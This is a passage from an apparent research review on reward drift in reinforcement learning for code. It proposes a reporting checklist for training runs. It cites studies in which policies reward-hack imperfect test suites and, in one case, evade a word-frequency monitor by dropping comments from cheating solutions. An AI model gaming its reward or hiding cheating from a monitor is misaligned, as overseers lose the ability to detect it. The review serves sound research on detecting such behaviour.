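The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable, so the reward must develop along with the policy. It argues that tests, rubrics and judges only approximate what the user wants, and that users often can't state their full requirements until they see a result that violates them. A stronger policy either finds more of the differences between the approximation and the real goal, or satisfies the reward so often that the reward stops providing a signal.

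A lack of learning signal and a flawed scorer are separate problems. When every rollout is correct, even a perfect scorer gives GRPO nothing to learn from, and the remedy is harder tasks rather than a better scorer. The scorer needs updating if policies keep finding new errors in it.

The team's own evidence for this is indirect. Its published comparison is between a monitor it kept updating and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. They hypothesize that the same decline occurs for scorers that do have a reference, such as test suites.

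Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a fixed monitor can fail. When they used a monitor based on word frequencies as the penalty, its AUC on the policy's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, meaning it usually rated cheating solutions as more honest than honest ones. The policy had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating solutions. Cheating rose back to 46% of passing solutions. The researchers noticed because a second monitor, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. But in the same project, fixed monitors that read the model's activations kept working. With a strong penalty, less than 1% of passing solutions were cheats even after 260 to 360 steps.

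Zhang's small-scale experiment is a counterexample, because the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow even though the tests never changed and the policies kept improving. But the models were small, and most of the accepted mistakes were specific to one task. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that a test suite with the same false-positive rate could lead to a quite different result if the tests for many tasks accepted the same mistake.

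The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the Qwen team's. A fixed reward may remain good enough for a whole run, but measuring its errors before training cannot show that it will. Repeating the measurement during training shows when the reward needs updating, and takes less work than rebuilding it on a schedule.

### What to report about a run

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their scorers well enough for others to compare results, and they propose a list of things to report. For a run on code, the main items are:

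| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Its name, version and settings, and separately the scorer used for the final evaluation |
| Scoring errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own programs at the start and end of training |
| Kind of error | Whether errors are random or systematic, and how the scorer responds to deliberate attacks if it is a model |
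| Training | The true reward, or the best available substitute, beside the training reward; both the best and the final checkpoint; variation between runs |
| Several attempts | How often at least one of k attempts succeeds, as well as how often a single attempt does |
| Comparisons | Results for more than one model family, for random rewards and for rewards that check only the format |
| Benchmarks | Tasks published after the model's training data was collected, a check for memorised answers, and results for each problem |
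| Data | Checked reference solutions, the scorer's verdicts and the code |

In the example of 1,000 rollouts, if the tests accept all correct code, the false-positive rate rises from 27 out of 727 wrong programs (3.7%) to 90 out of 640 (14.1%), and J falls from 0.96 to 0.86. A paper that reported only the starting values would make the reward look better than it was by the end of the run.

Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint shows whether quality peaked and then fell. Measuring success over several attempts can reveal a loss of variety even when single-attempt accuracy is stable. Gupta and Joshi also advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.
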